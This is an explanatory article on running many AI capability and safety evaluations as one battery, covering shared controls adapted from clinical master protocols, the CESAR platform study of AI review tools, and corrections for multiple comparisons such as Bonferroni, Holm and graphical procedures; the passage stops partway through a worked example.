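# Running many AI capability and safety evaluations as one battery: shared controls and correction for multiple comparisons

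## What a shared battery tests and how errors add up

An AI evaluation is a set of tasks used to measure what a model can do or how it behaves. Developers run evaluations to learn whether a new version writes better code than the last one, gives more help with dangerous requests, or refuses harmless ones more often. Governments and outside testers run them too, and almost all of these groups run more than one. A team that tests several candidate versions on a collection of evaluations gets a grid of scores, and usually compares each candidate with a baseline, often the model already released.

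A battery is a set of evaluations that a team plans, runs and analyses together. This saves work, because one set of baseline answers can serve as the control for many comparisons. But each comparison has a small chance of showing a difference that does not exist, so the chance of at least one such error grows with the number of comparisons. Medical statisticians have debated shared controls and multiple comparisons for decades, in trials that test several treatments under one plan, and much of what follows borrows from their work.

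### One comparison

Terms in AI testing are still used loosely. NAAIMES's *Automated Evaluation of Large Language Models* (2026), a best-practice document from a network of nine countries and the European Union, defines a test item as an individual question or problem, a trial as a single attempt at an item, and an evaluation as a set of tasks. It calls a set of evaluations run on one or more models a "testing run", which is similar to a battery but doesn't need a common plan or joint analysis. Many papers call a single evaluation a benchmark.

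Suppose a developer compares each of five candidate versions of a model with the released version on four evaluations, two of capability and two of safety, with 400 items in each. That makes 20 comparisons and, if all six models attempt every item once, 9,600 scored answers.

On one of the 20 evaluations, a coding test with 400 items, the released version gets 292 items right (73%) and candidate A gets 312 (78%). A may be better at coding, or these particular items may happen to suit it. Miller (2024), in *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, treats the items as a random draw from a much larger, unseen pool of possible questions, so a score on 400 of them only estimates the score on the whole pool. The null hypothesis is that the two models would have the same mean score over the whole pool. The p-value is the probability, if the null hypothesis is true, of a gap at least as large as the observed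 one. It is not the probability that the null hypothesis is true, although people often read it that way. By convention, evaluators reject the null hypothesis and declare a significant difference when the p-value is below 5%.

Both models answered the same items, so we analyse the difference in their scores on each item. Suppose A alone got 50 items right, the released version alone got 30 right, and the two scored the same on the other 320. The mean difference is 20/400, or 5 points. Its standard error, the typical size of the error from sampling the items, is √(Var(d)/n), where d is the difference on an item and n is the number of items. Here it is 2.2 points. A 95% confidence interval extends 1.96 standard errors either side of the estimate, in this case from 0.6 to 9.4 points. Intervals built this way cover the true difference 95% of the time. This one excludes zero, and the p-value is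 about 0.025.

An evaluator who treated the two scores as coming from separate sets of items would get a standard error of 3.0 points and a p-value of about 0.10, and so would not find a significant difference. Pairing reduces the standard error because models tend to get the same questions wrong, a gain Miller calls "free".

The formula assumes independent items. Some evaluations include several questions about the same passage of text, and on one of these Miller found that the correct standard error was three times the naive one. Even a single test that uses the naive standard error on such an evaluation produces far more than 5% false positives, and correcting for the number of tests does not fix this.

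A test produces a false positive, or Type I error, when it rejects a true null hypothesis, and a false negative, or Type II error, when it fails to reject a false one. In a safety evaluation, a false positive might lead a team to investigate a regression that does not exist or to credit a candidate with an improvement it does not have. A false negative might leave a real hazard unreported.

Power is the chance that a test detects an effect of a stated size, and the stated size matters a great deal. With item differences as variable as those in the coding example, 400 items give 80% power only when the true difference is about 6.3 points. If A's true advantage were 3 points, the test would find it roughly 27% of the time. Miller's formula for the number of items, in the simplest case, is

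n = (z₁ + z₂)² × Var(d) / δ²

where δ is the smallest difference worth detecting, z₁ is 1.96 for a 5% level and z₂ is 0.84 for 80% power. For a difference of 3 points the coding example would need about 1,750 items. Miller's own illustration, which assumes less noisy scores, needs 969. So the 400-item evaluations in the example are already weak instruments for small differences, and that is before any adjustment for the other 19 comparisons.

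### Twenty comparisons

At a 5% level, a test of a true null hypothesis has a 95% chance of producing no false positive. If a battery has 20 independent tests and every null hypothesis is true, the chance of no false positives is 0.95^20, or about 36%, so the chance of at least one is about 64%. That chance is about 23% with five tests and 40% with ten.

The 64% figure rests on two assumptions, and both are probably false for a real battery. The first is that no candidate differs from the released version on anything. If eight of the 20 differences are real, only 12 true null hypotheses can produce false positives, and the figure drops to 46%.

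The tests also aren't independent, because all five candidates are compared with the same released version on the same items. If the released version does badly by chance on the 400 coding items the team drew, all five candidates look better than they are. Mandujano Reyes (2026), in *Statistical Methods for Multiple Language Model Comparison on a Shared Evaluation*, simulated four equally good models on 400 shared questions and tested all six pairs, 2,000 times over. At least one false positive occurred in 19.2% of the runs, compared with the 26.5% expected from independent tests.

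That simulation compared every pair, but the same thing happens in the 20-comparison example, which compares each candidate with one baseline. If the five comparisons within an evaluation correlate at 0.5, a typical value for equal-sized groups with a common baseline, and the four evaluations draw their items separately, the chance of at least one false positive is about 55%. So 64% is only a benchmark for the size of the problem. The average number of false positives is 20 × 0.05, or one per battery, however the tests depend on each other. Dependence only makes the errors cluster, so more batteries have none and some have several.

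### Error rates over a family

To say what a correction is meant to achieve, statisticians sort the possible outcomes of m tests into a table. This is the version that Nguyen, Hees and Hofner (2023), in *Platform Trials*, use for clinical trials that compare several treatments with one control group:

| | Null hypothesis true | Null hypothesis false | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rejected | V (false positives) | S (true positives) | R |
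| Retained | U (true negatives) | T (false negatives) | m − R |
| Total | m₀ | m − m₀ | m |

An evaluator knows m and R. The other entries depend on which null hypotheses are true, and nobody knows that. The error rates below are therefore probabilities or averages over hypothetical repetitions of the battery.

A family is the set of tests that an error rate covers. The family-wise error rate (FWER) is the chance of at least one false positive in the family, P(V ≥ 1), where V is the number of false positives. The false discovery rate (FDR), which Yoav Benjamini and Yosef Hochberg introduced in 1995, is the expected share of false positives among the results declared positive, E[V/R]. Here R is the number of results declared positive, and V/R counts as zero when R is zero.

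Suppose eight of the 20 differences are real, and the team declares eight positive results, of which seven are right and one is wrong. Then V = 1, S = 7, U = 11 and T = 1. Under the FWER, this battery counts as a failure, just as one with five false positives would. Its false share is one in eight, or 12.5%, which many teams would accept. The two rates diverge as the number of real differences grows. They are equal when there are none, because every positive result is then false and the false share is either 0 or 1.

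Power can similarly be defined in more than one way for a family of tests. Nguyen and colleagues distinguish disjunctive power, the chance of detecting at least one of the real effects, from conjunctive power, the chance of detecting all of them. With eight real differences and independent tests that each have 80% power, disjunctive power is almost 100% and conjunctive power is only 17%. Disjunctive power is enough for a team that wants to know whether a candidate is worse on anything, but a team that wants a complete list of what got worse needs conjunctive power.

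The choice of family is contentious. The 20 comparisons could form one family, four families of five (one per evaluation), five families of four (one per candidate), or two families of ten (one for capability and one for safety). If the comparisons were independent, the chance of at least one false positive in a family would range from 19% to 64% across these choices, even with identical data. Nguyen and colleagues report that the epidemiologist Kenneth Rothman and Thomas Perneger, who both oppose adjustment, regard the choice as arbitrary, while other statisticians grant that it is partly subjective but deny that all choices are equally defensible. The second view seems more reasonable, because a decision about which candidate to release depends on particular comparisons, and a team can write down which ones before it sees any results.

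### Candidates, evaluations and repeated looks

Tests multiply in a battery from three sources, and a team can easily count one and overlook another.

Comparing many candidates is the most obvious source of false positives. A developer who compares five versions with the released one and promotes whichever looks best has picked the winner partly for its luck. Running many evaluations on a single candidate has a similar effect, because the more things a team measures, the more likely it is that some score will move by chance. Any large comparison has both problems. For a report on statistical methods, NIST, the US standards institute, ran 22 frontier language models on three popular benchmarks and analysed the results with a statistical model. Testing every pair of models on every benchmark instead would take 693 tests and, if no two models differed, would produce about 35 false positives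 on average at the 5% level.

Checking the same comparison repeatedly also raises the risk of a false positive, and this is easier to miss. An evaluator who checks the coding comparison after 100, 200, 300 and 400 items, and stops as soon as the p-value drops below 5%, has about a 13% chance of a false positive. Results also arrive in stages when a team revises its procedure between runs. NAAIMES accepts that evaluators may need to adjust prompts across successive runs, for instance to reduce refusals, and to refine scoring rubrics after they see early outputs. Adjusting prompts is reasonable because a badly prompted model will score below its real ability. But if the team keeps adjusting until a candidate beats the baseline and then stops, each run was another chance for a false positive. NAAIMES asks evaluators to document every iteration, including what they changed and how it affected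 the results, which at least lets a reader count the looks. It also describes preregistration, in which the research approach and objectives are agreed before data collection, as best practice. For a battery, that would be the natural time to decide which comparisons to correct together as a family.

### What benchmark papers report

Few published benchmark papers run the statistical tests that a correction for multiple comparisons would apply to. For *Measuring what Matters*, Bean, Kearns and colleagues (2025) searched the proceedings of six leading machine-learning and language-processing conferences and had 29 experts review the 445 papers that introduced or substantially changed a language-model benchmark. Only 16.0% of the papers used uncertainty estimates or statistical tests to compare results, and a paper with error bars but no correction could count towards that figure. *How to Run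 Statistics over LLM Judges and Trust the Results* (Arawjo, 2026) states the finding slightly more broadly, as only 16% of over 400 benchmark papers reporting any statistics.

The 16% figure covers papers from 2018 to 2024 and leaves out benchmarks that companies released without peer review, so it does not describe how developers run their internal batteries. Most papers had a single main reviewer, and where two reviewed the same paper, their agreement across all questions was moderate. *EvalSafetyGap* (2026) also notes that the 16% does not imply that all reported differences are noise. Still, practice would have to have improved enormously since 2024 to be good now, and NIST's *Towards Best Practices for Automated Benchmark Evaluations* describes consistent evaluation practices as "only beginning to emerge".

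The missing statistics can alter conclusions. Mandujano Reyes compared six small open models on 1,497 shared questions, where only 5.3 points separated the best from the worst, and tested all 15 pairs. Five pairs differed significantly without correction, and three still did after a standard correction for the number of tests. The other two differences may still be real, but the evidence for them doesn't meet the stricter standard, and people disagree about whether that standard is the right one.

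### Five positions

There are five broad positions on how a team should handle the growth of error across a battery:

- Control the chance of any false finding in the battery, so that readers can rely on every difference the team reports.
- Judge each question on its own at the usual level, because the evidence about one candidate does not get weaker when someone tests another beside it.
- Limit the expected share of false findings among the positive results, and accept a few errors in return for more real discoveries.
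- Fit one statistical model to all the scores and estimate the differences jointly, instead of running many separate tests and correcting them afterwards.
- Guard against missed hazards first, since in safety testing a false negative can cost far more than a false alarm.

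## Basket, umbrella and platform designs applied to AI models

All five positions presuppose a battery planned as a whole, and medicine has the most developed methods for planning one. An ordinary clinical trial compares one drug with one control in one disease. A sponsor studying several drugs or diseases can run a separate trial for each or combine them under a master protocol, a single written plan that governs several sub-studies. The clearest definitions come from *Master Protocols for Drug and Biological Product Development* (2026), a nonbinding draft guidance that the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) revised in June 2026.

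No AI laboratory or safety institute appears to have published a capability and safety battery run under a basket, umbrella or platform design. The AI versions are adapted from medicine and have almost no track record of their own.

### The three designs

A basket trial evaluates one drug in several diseases, or in several subtypes of one disease. In a 2015 example, David Hyman and colleagues gave vemurafenib, a melanoma drug that targets a mutation in the BRAF gene, to 122 patients with the same mutation in other cancers. About 42% of the lung cancer patients responded, but none of the ten colorectal cancer patients who took vemurafenib alone did. The trial had no control group.

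In AI testing, a basket is one candidate tested on many tasks or hazards, such as one of the five versions in the 20-comparison example tested on all four evaluations. The vemurafenib result is a good reason to look at each evaluation separately. A candidate that gains 5 points on three evaluations and loses 12 on the fourth has an average gain of 0.75 points, so the average alone doesn't show the large regression. FDA accepts that a basket trial may estimate the average effect across diseases, or may borrow information between them through a joint statistical model, but it still wants an estimate for each disease.

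An umbrella trial evaluates several drugs together in a single disease. The British trial MS-SMART fits this definition. It randomised 445 patients with secondary progressive multiple sclerosis to amiloride, fluoxetine, riluzole or a placebo, in groups of about 111, and found that none of the three drugs slowed brain shrinkage. Three separate trials with groups of that size would have needed two more placebo groups, or about 220 more patients. The AI equivalent is to run five versions of a model on one coding evaluation, with the released version in place of the placebo.

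A platform trial can add and drop treatments while it runs. RECOVERY, which began in British hospitals in March 2020, compared several treatments for covid-19 with usual care under a single protocol. It added tocilizumab in April. In June it dropped hydroxychloroquine, which had not reduced deaths, and reported that dexamethasone had reduced them.

Platforms suit AI development well because new versions keep arriving. Many developers probably have something like a platform already, a standing set of evaluations that every new version goes through. A platform design also needs a written plan, especially a rule about which control data a candidate added later may use. By the time a sixth candidate is added, the control answers from the released version may be weeks old and may come from different software. FDA generally wants a drug compared only with control patients who enrolled in the same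 period and could have received that drug.

A trial can also combine these designs, and FDA notes that some platform trials study several drugs in several diseases. In the 20-comparison example, running all the evaluations on one candidate is a basket design, and comparing all the candidates on one evaluation is an umbrella design. FDA calls the study of one drug in one disease a substudy, so each of the 20 comparisons corresponds to a substudy.

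Only the umbrella side of the example reduces the amount of control data needed. The released version's answers to the coding items can serve as the control for all five candidates on coding, but not for comparing how often they refuse harmless requests. A team that adds a fifth evaluation therefore has to run the control on it too, but it can add a sixth candidate without rerunning the control, provided the existing control data are still valid.

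### What the common protocol has to fix

Trials under a master protocol share a schedule of visits, measurement procedures, data systems and oversight committees. For a battery of AI evaluations, the team should settle the following before the first run:

- The candidates, down to the exact version, system prompt, sampling settings and safeguards, and the conditions on which a later candidate may join.
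- The control, just as precisely. "The released version" is too vague if the developer might update that version halfway through.
- The items in each evaluation, and what happens when one turns out to have a wrong answer key. If the team drops an item, it should drop it for every model.
- The harness, which is the software, prompts, tools and scoring rules through which a model is tested. Limits on time and tokens belong here as well.
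- The scoring: who or what grades the answers, and by what rubric. FDA regards double-blinding, where neither patients nor investigators know who received what, as the best protection against bias. An evaluator can do something similar by hiding from the grader which model wrote an answer.
- The number of runs, meaning how many times each model attempts each item, and how the team will treat runs that crash.
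- The stopping rules: when a candidate may leave early, on what evidence, and how many interim looks the team will take.
- The analysis, including the families of tests and any comparisons between candidates. FDA asks sponsors who want to compare drugs with each other to say so in advance.
- Who may change any of this, and how they record the change.

The last item is easy to neglect in software, where anyone with access to the code can alter a prompt in a minute. FDA treats a new drug or patient population as a protocol amendment, which the sponsor should normally submit at least 30 days before starting that part of the trial. The sponsor sends a clean copy, a copy with tracked changes and a separate list of the changes. For major changes, FDA also asks for the status of every substudy. A month's notice would be far too long for most AI batteries. But a dated entry, made before a new candidate's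 first run and stating which results its author had already seen, would take little effort and let an outsider judge whether those results influenced the change.

Results can also leak between arms. Suppose a sponsor publishes the comparison of drug A with the shared control while drug B is still in the trial. Anyone who can see the pooled results of drug B and the control can then use the published control results to work out roughly how drug B is doing. FDA recommends limiting who sees such data and having an independent committee monitor them. AI developers have a related problem, which may be worse. If the people training candidate F can read the item-level results of candidates A to E, they can adjust F to those items before it enters the battery. F would then beat the control on the 400 items without being better on the larger pool from which they came. Keeping item-level results from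 the people who train later candidates would help, though this is hard for a small team.

FDA warns that master protocols can take longer to start and need close coordination when several parties are involved. A developer with a single candidate and a single question does not need a master protocol.

### What sharing a control saves

If a team ran the 20 comparisons as separate studies, each study would need one run of the candidate and one of the released version as its control. With 400 items per evaluation, those 40 runs would require 16,000 answers. With a shared control, the released version runs only once on each evaluation, so six models on four evaluations require 24 runs and 9,600 answers, which is 40% fewer.

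Testing m candidates on one evaluation takes m + 1 runs with a shared control and 2m runs if each candidate has its own control. Sharing the control saves 25% of the runs with two candidates and 45% with ten, and the saving approaches but never reaches 50% as m grows.

For automated evaluations, the real saving is smaller, because a developer who has stored the released version's answers is unlikely to generate them again for each candidate. Generating the 6,400 extra answers may also cost very little if the items are short questions.

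Every model can answer every item, which made the paired coding comparison possible. In a medical trial, a patient usually receives only one of the treatments, and nobody can observe how that patient would have done on another. Rerunning a model is also often cheap, and answering an item once does not affect its later answers unless someone has trained it on the item or kept a record in its memory. So when a candidate arrives late, rerunning the released version alongside it may be a better use of money than arguing that the old answers are still valid.

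Sharing controls matters much more when human work is the main expense of an evaluation. If experts take three minutes to grade each answer, 16,000 answers need 800 hours and 9,600 need 480. Agent tasks that run for many hours can also be expensive, even with automatic scoring.

The case for sharing a control group is strongest in uplift studies, which measure how much an AI system improves what people can do by comparing people who use it with people who don't. Someone who has worked through a laboratory protocol with an AI system's help can't later serve as a control on the same task. According to FDA, patients may sometimes join a second substudy after a washout period, in which the effects of the first drug wear off, but participants in an uplift study keep what they have learned. If a team tests five AI systems with 100 people in each group, five separate studies need 1,000 participants,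 while one study with a shared control group needs 600.

### How large the control group should be

The 600 people do not have to form six equal groups. The control group appears in all five comparisons and each AI group in only one, so adding a person to the control group improves more comparisons than adding one to an AI group.

Let N be the total number of participants, m the number of arms compared with the control, and p the share of participants in the control group. Each arm then has N(1 − p)/m participants. If the outcomes in all groups have the same variance, σ², the variance of the difference between one arm and the control is

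σ² × [ m / (N(1 − p)) + 1 / (Np) ]

Moving people into the control group makes the second term smaller and the first term larger. The sum is smallest where its derivative with respect to p is zero, which gives

m / (1 − p)² = 1 / p²

and therefore p = 1/(1 + √m). At that point the control group has √m times as many participants as each arm. FDA gives this derivation in an appendix and illustrates it with four drugs, where √4 is 2 and 600 participants divide into 200 controls and 100 people per drug. RECOVERY had roughly this ratio in its dexamethasone comparison, with 4,321 patients on usual care and 2,104 on the drug.

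With the best allocation, the variance is σ²(1 + √m)²/N. With equal groups it is 2σ²(m + 1)/N. For five arms, (1 + √5)² is about 10.5 and 2(m + 1) is 12, so the variance of each comparison with the control falls by about 13%:

| 600 participants, five arms | Equal groups | √5 rule |
|---|---|---|
| People in the control group | 100 | 185 |
| People in each arm | 100 | 83 |
| Variance, arm against control | 0.0200σ² | 0.0175σ² |
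| Variance, arm against arm | 0.0200σ² | 0.0241σ² |

A team with equal groups would need about 688 participants to match the precision of the √5 rule. The gain is modest, since a 13% cut in variance narrows a confidence interval by only about 7%, but it is worth having when the team has to recruit and pay scientists as participants. FDA also mentions that a larger control group is less likely to do unusually well or badly by chance, which would distort several comparisons at once.

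Enlarging the control group takes 17 people from each AI system's arm, which makes comparisons between two systems about 20% more variable (last row of the table). A team that mainly wants to know which of the five systems gives the most help is better off keeping the groups equal, or even shrinking the control group.

The assumption of equal variances can also fail badly in safety work. Suppose a task is so hard that only 5% of people succeed without AI, and 30% succeed with it. Success rates near zero vary little, so the standard deviation is about 0.22 in the control group and 0.46 in the AI groups. The best ratio is then √m times the control group's standard deviation divided by that of the AI groups. For five arms this is about 1.06, so nearly equal groups are best. Since many studies of dangerous capabilities choose tasks that unaided people can rarely do, a team should estimate the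 control group's success rate in a pilot before applying the √m rule.

In a platform, the allocation ratio set by the rule changes each time an arm enters or leaves. FDA's example is a trial that moves from a ratio of √2:1:1 to √3:1:1:1 when a third drug joins. The analysis then has to account for the change, for instance by comparing each drug with the control within each period and combining the results. A simple comparison of averages would overstate a drug's benefit if participants who enrolled early tend to do better and were also more likely to receive the drug.

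The √m rule matters little in an ordinary model-only evaluation, because every model attempts the same items. It can help decide how many times each model attempts an item. Extra attempts by the released version reduce the noise from a model answering the same question differently on different tries, but they don't reduce the chance variation from which 400 items the team drew.

### CESAR, a platform study of AI tools

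The closest published case of AI evaluation under a master protocol comes from medical research. Cochrane is an international network of researchers that produces systematic reviews, which find, assess and combine the studies on a health question. A review often takes more than a year, and research cited in *Faster yet Reliable Systematic Reviews with AI* (Tahmasebi, Eisele-Metzger and Gartlehner, 2026) suggests that around 15% of the data items reviewers extract contain errors, most of them minor. The paper also cites a 2022 survey in which 89% of respondents had used an automation tool. The biggest barrier to using such tools was that reviewers did not know how well a given one performed.

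The published protocol *Cochrane evaluation of (semi-)automated review methods* (Gartlehner, Banda and colleagues, 2026) describes CESAR, Cochrane's adaptive platform study, which is modelled on clinical platform trials. The study compares AI tools with a common control, the conventional human process in which two trained researchers complete each step independently. It covers three tasks: screening titles and abstracts, screening full texts, and extracting data from the studies that qualify. Because the design is adaptive, the investigators can drop or add tools in response to interim results without restarting the study.

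Laser AI and Nested Knowledge were the first tools to enter. Cochrane chose them from 48 submissions after its advisory group ranked the finalists. Five lower-ranked finalists are on a reserve list to replace, in order of rank, any tool that fails. Cochrane says that selection is not an endorsement.

The principal investigator presented the details in April 2026 at the National Academies' public webinar *AI Use Across the Systematic Review Workflow* (2026). According to Gartlehner's *Cochrane Evaluation of (Semi-) Automated Review Methods*, the study uses a convenience sample of 10 to 15 updates of existing Cochrane reviews, chosen for availability rather than at random. It allocates the tools by block randomisation, which assigns arms at random within small blocks. This keeps the numbers balanced throughout, which is useful with so few reviews. The review teams complete tasks by the conventional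 method, with AI assistance, or with full automation.

Besides accuracy, the investigators measure the total time from starting a task to having a verified result, users' ratings of each tool on the System Usability Scale (a standard questionnaire scored from 0 to 100), and the effect of errors on a review's statistical results and its ratings of how certain the evidence is. They also repeat each fully automated task ten times in one day to see whether the answers change. This captures random variation but would miss changes that a vendor makes to its software later in the study, which are a real possibility because the study is planned to last six to eight months.

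Each tool has to stay clear of two boundaries on every measure:

| Measure | Stop if the estimate is | Stop if the 95% interval's upper limit is |
|---|---|---|
| Screening: sensitivity | below 80% | below 95% |
| Full-text screening: specificity | below 50% | below 60% |
| Data extraction: sensitivity | below 90% | below 98% |
| Data extraction: major errors | above 3% | above 2.5% |
| Usability score | below 57 | below 75 |

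In screening, sensitivity is the share of eligible studies a tool keeps, and specificity is the share of ineligible studies it rejects. A major error is one that could lead to a wrong conclusion if uncorrected.

Gartlehner points out in *What makes Cochrane's new AI study innovative?* that reviewers have not agreed on what counts as good enough, so the investigators based the boundaries on expert advice and a survey of what people in the field expect from AI. The first boundary is the 25th percentile of expectations, so a tool below it falls short of what about three-quarters of users expect. The second is the 75th percentile. If even the optimistic end of a tool's confidence interval falls short of that level, the investigators consider the tool too unpromising to continue.

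Suppose a tool finds 36 of 40 eligible studies, a sensitivity of 90%. The estimate clears the first boundary of 80%, and the upper limit of its interval, about 96%, clears the second, so the tool stays in. If it finds 360 of 400, the sensitivity is the same, but the upper limit falls to about 93% and the tool is dropped. The second boundary is lenient when data are scarce and becomes stricter as they accumulate, which is sensible for an interim look. However, a tool that stays in hasn't shown that it meets the standard. Gartlehner calls the second boundary a non-inferiority margin, but a conventional non-inferiority test would require the lower limit of the interval to clear the margin.

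Another problem is that the slides apply the upper limit of the interval to the whole column, including the row for major errors, where the optimistic end is the lower limit. Taken literally, the rule would remove a tool that had made no major errors in 100 items, because its upper limit would still be about 3.6%. This may only be a slip in a slide, but a team needs to resolve such ambiguities before the first interim analysis, while nobody knows which reading would favour which tool.

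In a public comment on the protocol, Vanessa Bertolucci asked for it to make clear whether tools are removed by fixed rules or by a committee's judgement, because outsiders find discretionary decisions hard to audit afterwards. The boundaries in the slides look like fixed rules. The question is relevant here because RTI International, one of Gartlehner's two institutions, bought a stake in Nested Knowledge in 2024. He disclosed this and reports no personal interest in either tool. Fixed rules would protect the study's credibility, and his own, if a close decision went in Nested Knowledge's favour.

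CESAR offers much less guidance on multiple comparisons. If both tools do all three tasks in both semi-automated and fully automated form, there are 12 comparisons with the human control, each involving several measures. But Gartlehner describes the statistical analysis as "exploratory and descriptive", so the study is not designed to declare significant differences or to limit how many of them are false. This is probably appropriate with 10 to 15 reviews, because records from the same review resemble one another, and thousands of screened abstracts therefore contain much less independent information than the same number of unrelated ones would.

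The University for Continuing Education Krems, Gartlehner's other institution, lists the project as running from 5 March to 30 November 2026. Cochrane planned interim analyses for mid-2026 and results for later that year. It had apparently published neither by October.

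## The case for controlling any false finding in the battery

The strictest of the five positions is that a team should keep the chance of even one false finding in the battery below a fixed level, normally 5%. One reason is that readers pick out the most striking results, which are the ones that chance is most likely to have exaggerated. Given a table of 20 comparisons, a manager looks for the candidate with the best coding score, a journalist looks for the safety evaluation that got worse, and customers look for a ranking.

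Suppose all five candidates are exactly as good at coding as the released version. With the standard error of 2.2 points from the coding example, and comparisons that correlate at 0.5, the highest-scoring candidate will on average appear 1.8 points better than the released version. Even an honest team can therefore report a false improvement just by reporting its best result.

Controlling the family-wise error rate (FWER) protects readers who select in this way. If the chance of any false positive in the family is at most 5%, the chance that a reader picks one is also at most 5%, whatever rule the reader uses, because a reader can pick a false positive only if the table contains one. With unadjusted tests, about 55% of batteries in the 20-comparison example would contain at least one false positive if no candidate really differed.

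Drug regulators adopted this reasoning because a single false claim can put an ineffective drug on the market. FDA's *Multiple Endpoints in Clinical Trials* (2022), which covers trials that measure a drug's effect in several ways, considers a sponsor who will claim success if the drug works on any one measure. With ten independent measures, the chance of a false claim in the drug's favour rises from 2.5% to about 22%. A developer who announces an improvement if any of 20 comparisons shows one is in the same position, and also has a commercial interest in the result.

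The FDA wants the error rate controlled no matter which measures the drug fails to affect, or how many. Statisticians call this strong control. Weak control limits the error rate only when every null hypothesis is true, so it is of little use in a battery where some candidates almost certainly differ from the released version.

The parallel with drug approval is closest when a developer publishes a claim or releases a model because of one result, and weaker when engineers use a battery to find leads they will retest. The guidance also does not address trials of several different drugs under a master protocol, which are the medical trials most like comparing five candidates with one released version.

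### Bonferroni and Holm

The simplest way to control the FWER is the Bonferroni correction, which divides the 5% equally among the tests. With m tests, a result counts as significant only if its p-value is at or below 0.05/m. Each true null hypothesis then has at most a 0.05/m chance of producing a false positive, and there are at most m true nulls. The chance of at least one false positive cannot exceed the sum of these separate chances, so it is at most 5%, however the tests depend on each other.

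In the 20-comparison example, the p-value limit is 0.05/20, or 0.0025. Candidate A's coding result has a p-value of about 0.025, ten times the limit. To meet the limit, A would have needed an observed advantage of about 6.7 points on the 400 items, compared with 4.4 points without the adjustment.

Sture Holm published a less wasteful version in 1979. It works through the p-values from the smallest to the largest:

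1. Compare the smallest p-value with 0.05/m. If it is larger than that, stop and declare nothing.
2. If it passes, compare the next one with 0.05/(m − 1), the one after with 0.05/(m − 2), and so on.
3. At the first failure, stop. That comparison and all those with larger p-values fail.

To see why the limits can safely loosen, suppose eight of the 20 differences are real, so 12 null hypotheses are true. Holm's procedure can reject at most eight hypotheses before its first false rejection, so the limit at that point is at most 0.05/12. The chance that any of the 12 true null hypotheses has a p-value that small is at most 12 × 0.05/12, which is again 5%.

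Suppose a team compares the five candidates with the released version on the two safety evaluations and gets the ten p-values below. The adjusted values are corrected for multiple comparisons, so a reader can compare them directly with 0.05.

| p-value | Bonferroni-adjusted | Holm's limit | Holm-adjusted |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.001 | 0.010 | 0.0050 | 0.010 |
| 0.004 | 0.040 | 0.0056 | 0.036 |
| 0.011 | 0.110 | 0.0063 | 0.088 |
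| 0.018 | 0.180 | 0.0071 | 0.126 |
| 0.024 | 0.240 | 0.0083 | 0.144 |
| 0.041 | 0.410 | 0.0100 | 0.205 |
| 0.12 | 1 | 0.0125 | 0.480 |
| 0.30 | 1 | 0.0167 | 0.900 |
| 0.52 | 1 | 0.0250 | 1 |
| 0.81 | 1 | 0.0500 | 1 |

Six comparisons pass at the unadjusted 5% level. Only two pass the Bonferroni limit of 0.005, and the same two pass Holm. If the third p-value had been 0.006 instead of 0.011, it would have passed Holm but failed Bonferroni.

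Some of the four differences that lose significance after correction are probably real. If no candidate differed from the released version, the team would expect an average of 0.5 false positives in ten tests, but it found six significant results. A supporter of FWER control can accept this and still refuse to announce the four differences, because nobody knows which of them are real.

Every comparison that passes Bonferroni also passes Holm, so there is little reason to use Bonferroni for testing alone. Bonferroni does, however, come with matching confidence intervals. Candidate A's interval, widened for 20 comparisons, runs from about −1.7 to 11.7 points. Matching intervals for Holm are harder to construct. *Informative Simultaneous Confidence Intervals for Graphical Test Procedures* (2024) proposes a method for Holm and several related procedures.

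### Closed testing

Holm's method is a special case of closed testing. Suppose a team makes three comparisons, A, B and C, with p-values of 0.010, 0.020 and 0.040. Each has its own null hypothesis of no difference, and there are also four combined ones: that A and B both show no difference, that A and C do, that B and C do, and that all three do. The team may declare a difference for C only if it can reject all four hypotheses that include C, each with an ordinary test at the 5% level.

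This controls the FWER because one of the seven hypotheses covers exactly the comparisons with no true difference. The team can't falsely claim a difference in any of them without also rejecting that hypothesis, which is true, and the chance of that is at most 5%.

A team can use any valid test for the combined hypotheses. With Bonferroni tests, it can reject the hypothesis about all three if at least one p-value is at or below 0.0167, and A's is 0.010. It can reject a hypothesis about a pair if at least one of the two p-values is at or below 0.025. A's and B's both are, and every pair includes A or B. It can reject a single hypothesis if the p-value is at or below 0.05, which is true of all three. The team therefore rejects all seven hypotheses and can declare all three differences, while plain Bonferroni would have allowed only A. Holm gives the same result because it is closed testing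 with Bonferroni tests throughout, as *Optimizing Graphical Procedures for Multiplicity Control in a Confirmatory Clinical Trial* (2019) explains.

With m comparisons, there are 2^m − 1 individual and combined hypotheses, or 1,048,575 for the 20-comparison example. Shortcuts like Holm's reach the same decisions in at most m steps. *Adjusted inference for multiple testing procedure in group sequential designs* (2023) describes this saving for the whole class of procedures to which Holm's belongs.

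### Planned orders and graphs

Holm treats all comparisons as equally important, but a team that cares more about some than others can divide the 5% unequally. *Weighted Holm Procedures* (2026) uses an example with weights of 1, 2 and 3 and p-values of 0.010, 0.014 and 0.3. The starting limits are 0.0083, 0.0167 and 0.025, so only the second comparison passes at first. Its share then goes to the other two in proportion to their weights. This raises the first comparison's limit to 0.0125, so that comparison passes too.

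Another remedy is to fix the order of the tests in advance. In the fixed-sequence method, the team tests each comparison at the full 5% and stops at the first one that isn't significant. The 5% doesn't have to be divided among the comparisons, because a false positive is possible only if the first true null hypothesis in the list is rejected, and the chance of that is at most 5%. The risk is that a p-value of 0.06 at the top of the list prevents the team from declaring any later result significant, even one with a p-value of 0.0001. This makes a fixed order a poor way to search for regressions, since a team rarely knows beforehand which evaluation will show one. The fallback method reserves part of the 5% for later tests, so the team can still run them after an earlier one fails.

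Gatekeeping applies the same idea to groups of tests. Secondary tests are carried out only after some or all of the primary tests have succeeded. Frank Bretz and colleagues published a graphical framework in 2009 that covers gatekeeping, fixed sequences, the fallback method and Holm's method, according to *graphMTP* (2026), which describes an interface for designing such procedures.

In a graph, each comparison is a point with a share of the 5%, its error allowance. Arrows leading out of a point show where its allowance goes once the comparison succeeds. Suppose a team wants to show that one candidate improves on the released version, with two safety evaluations (misuse and refusals) as primary tests and two capability evaluations (coding and maths) as secondary ones. The team decides the following in advance:

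- Misuse and refusals start with 2.5% each, and coding and maths with nothing.
- If misuse succeeds, half of its allowance goes to refusals and half to coding.
- If refusals succeeds, half of its allowance goes to misuse and half to maths.
- Coding and maths pass everything to each other.

The results all favour the candidate, with p-values of 0.010 for misuse, 0.030 for refusals, 0.018 for coding and 0.040 for maths. The misuse result passes because its p-value is below its limit of 0.025. This raises the limits for refusals to 0.0375 and for coding to 0.0125, so the refusals result now passes too.

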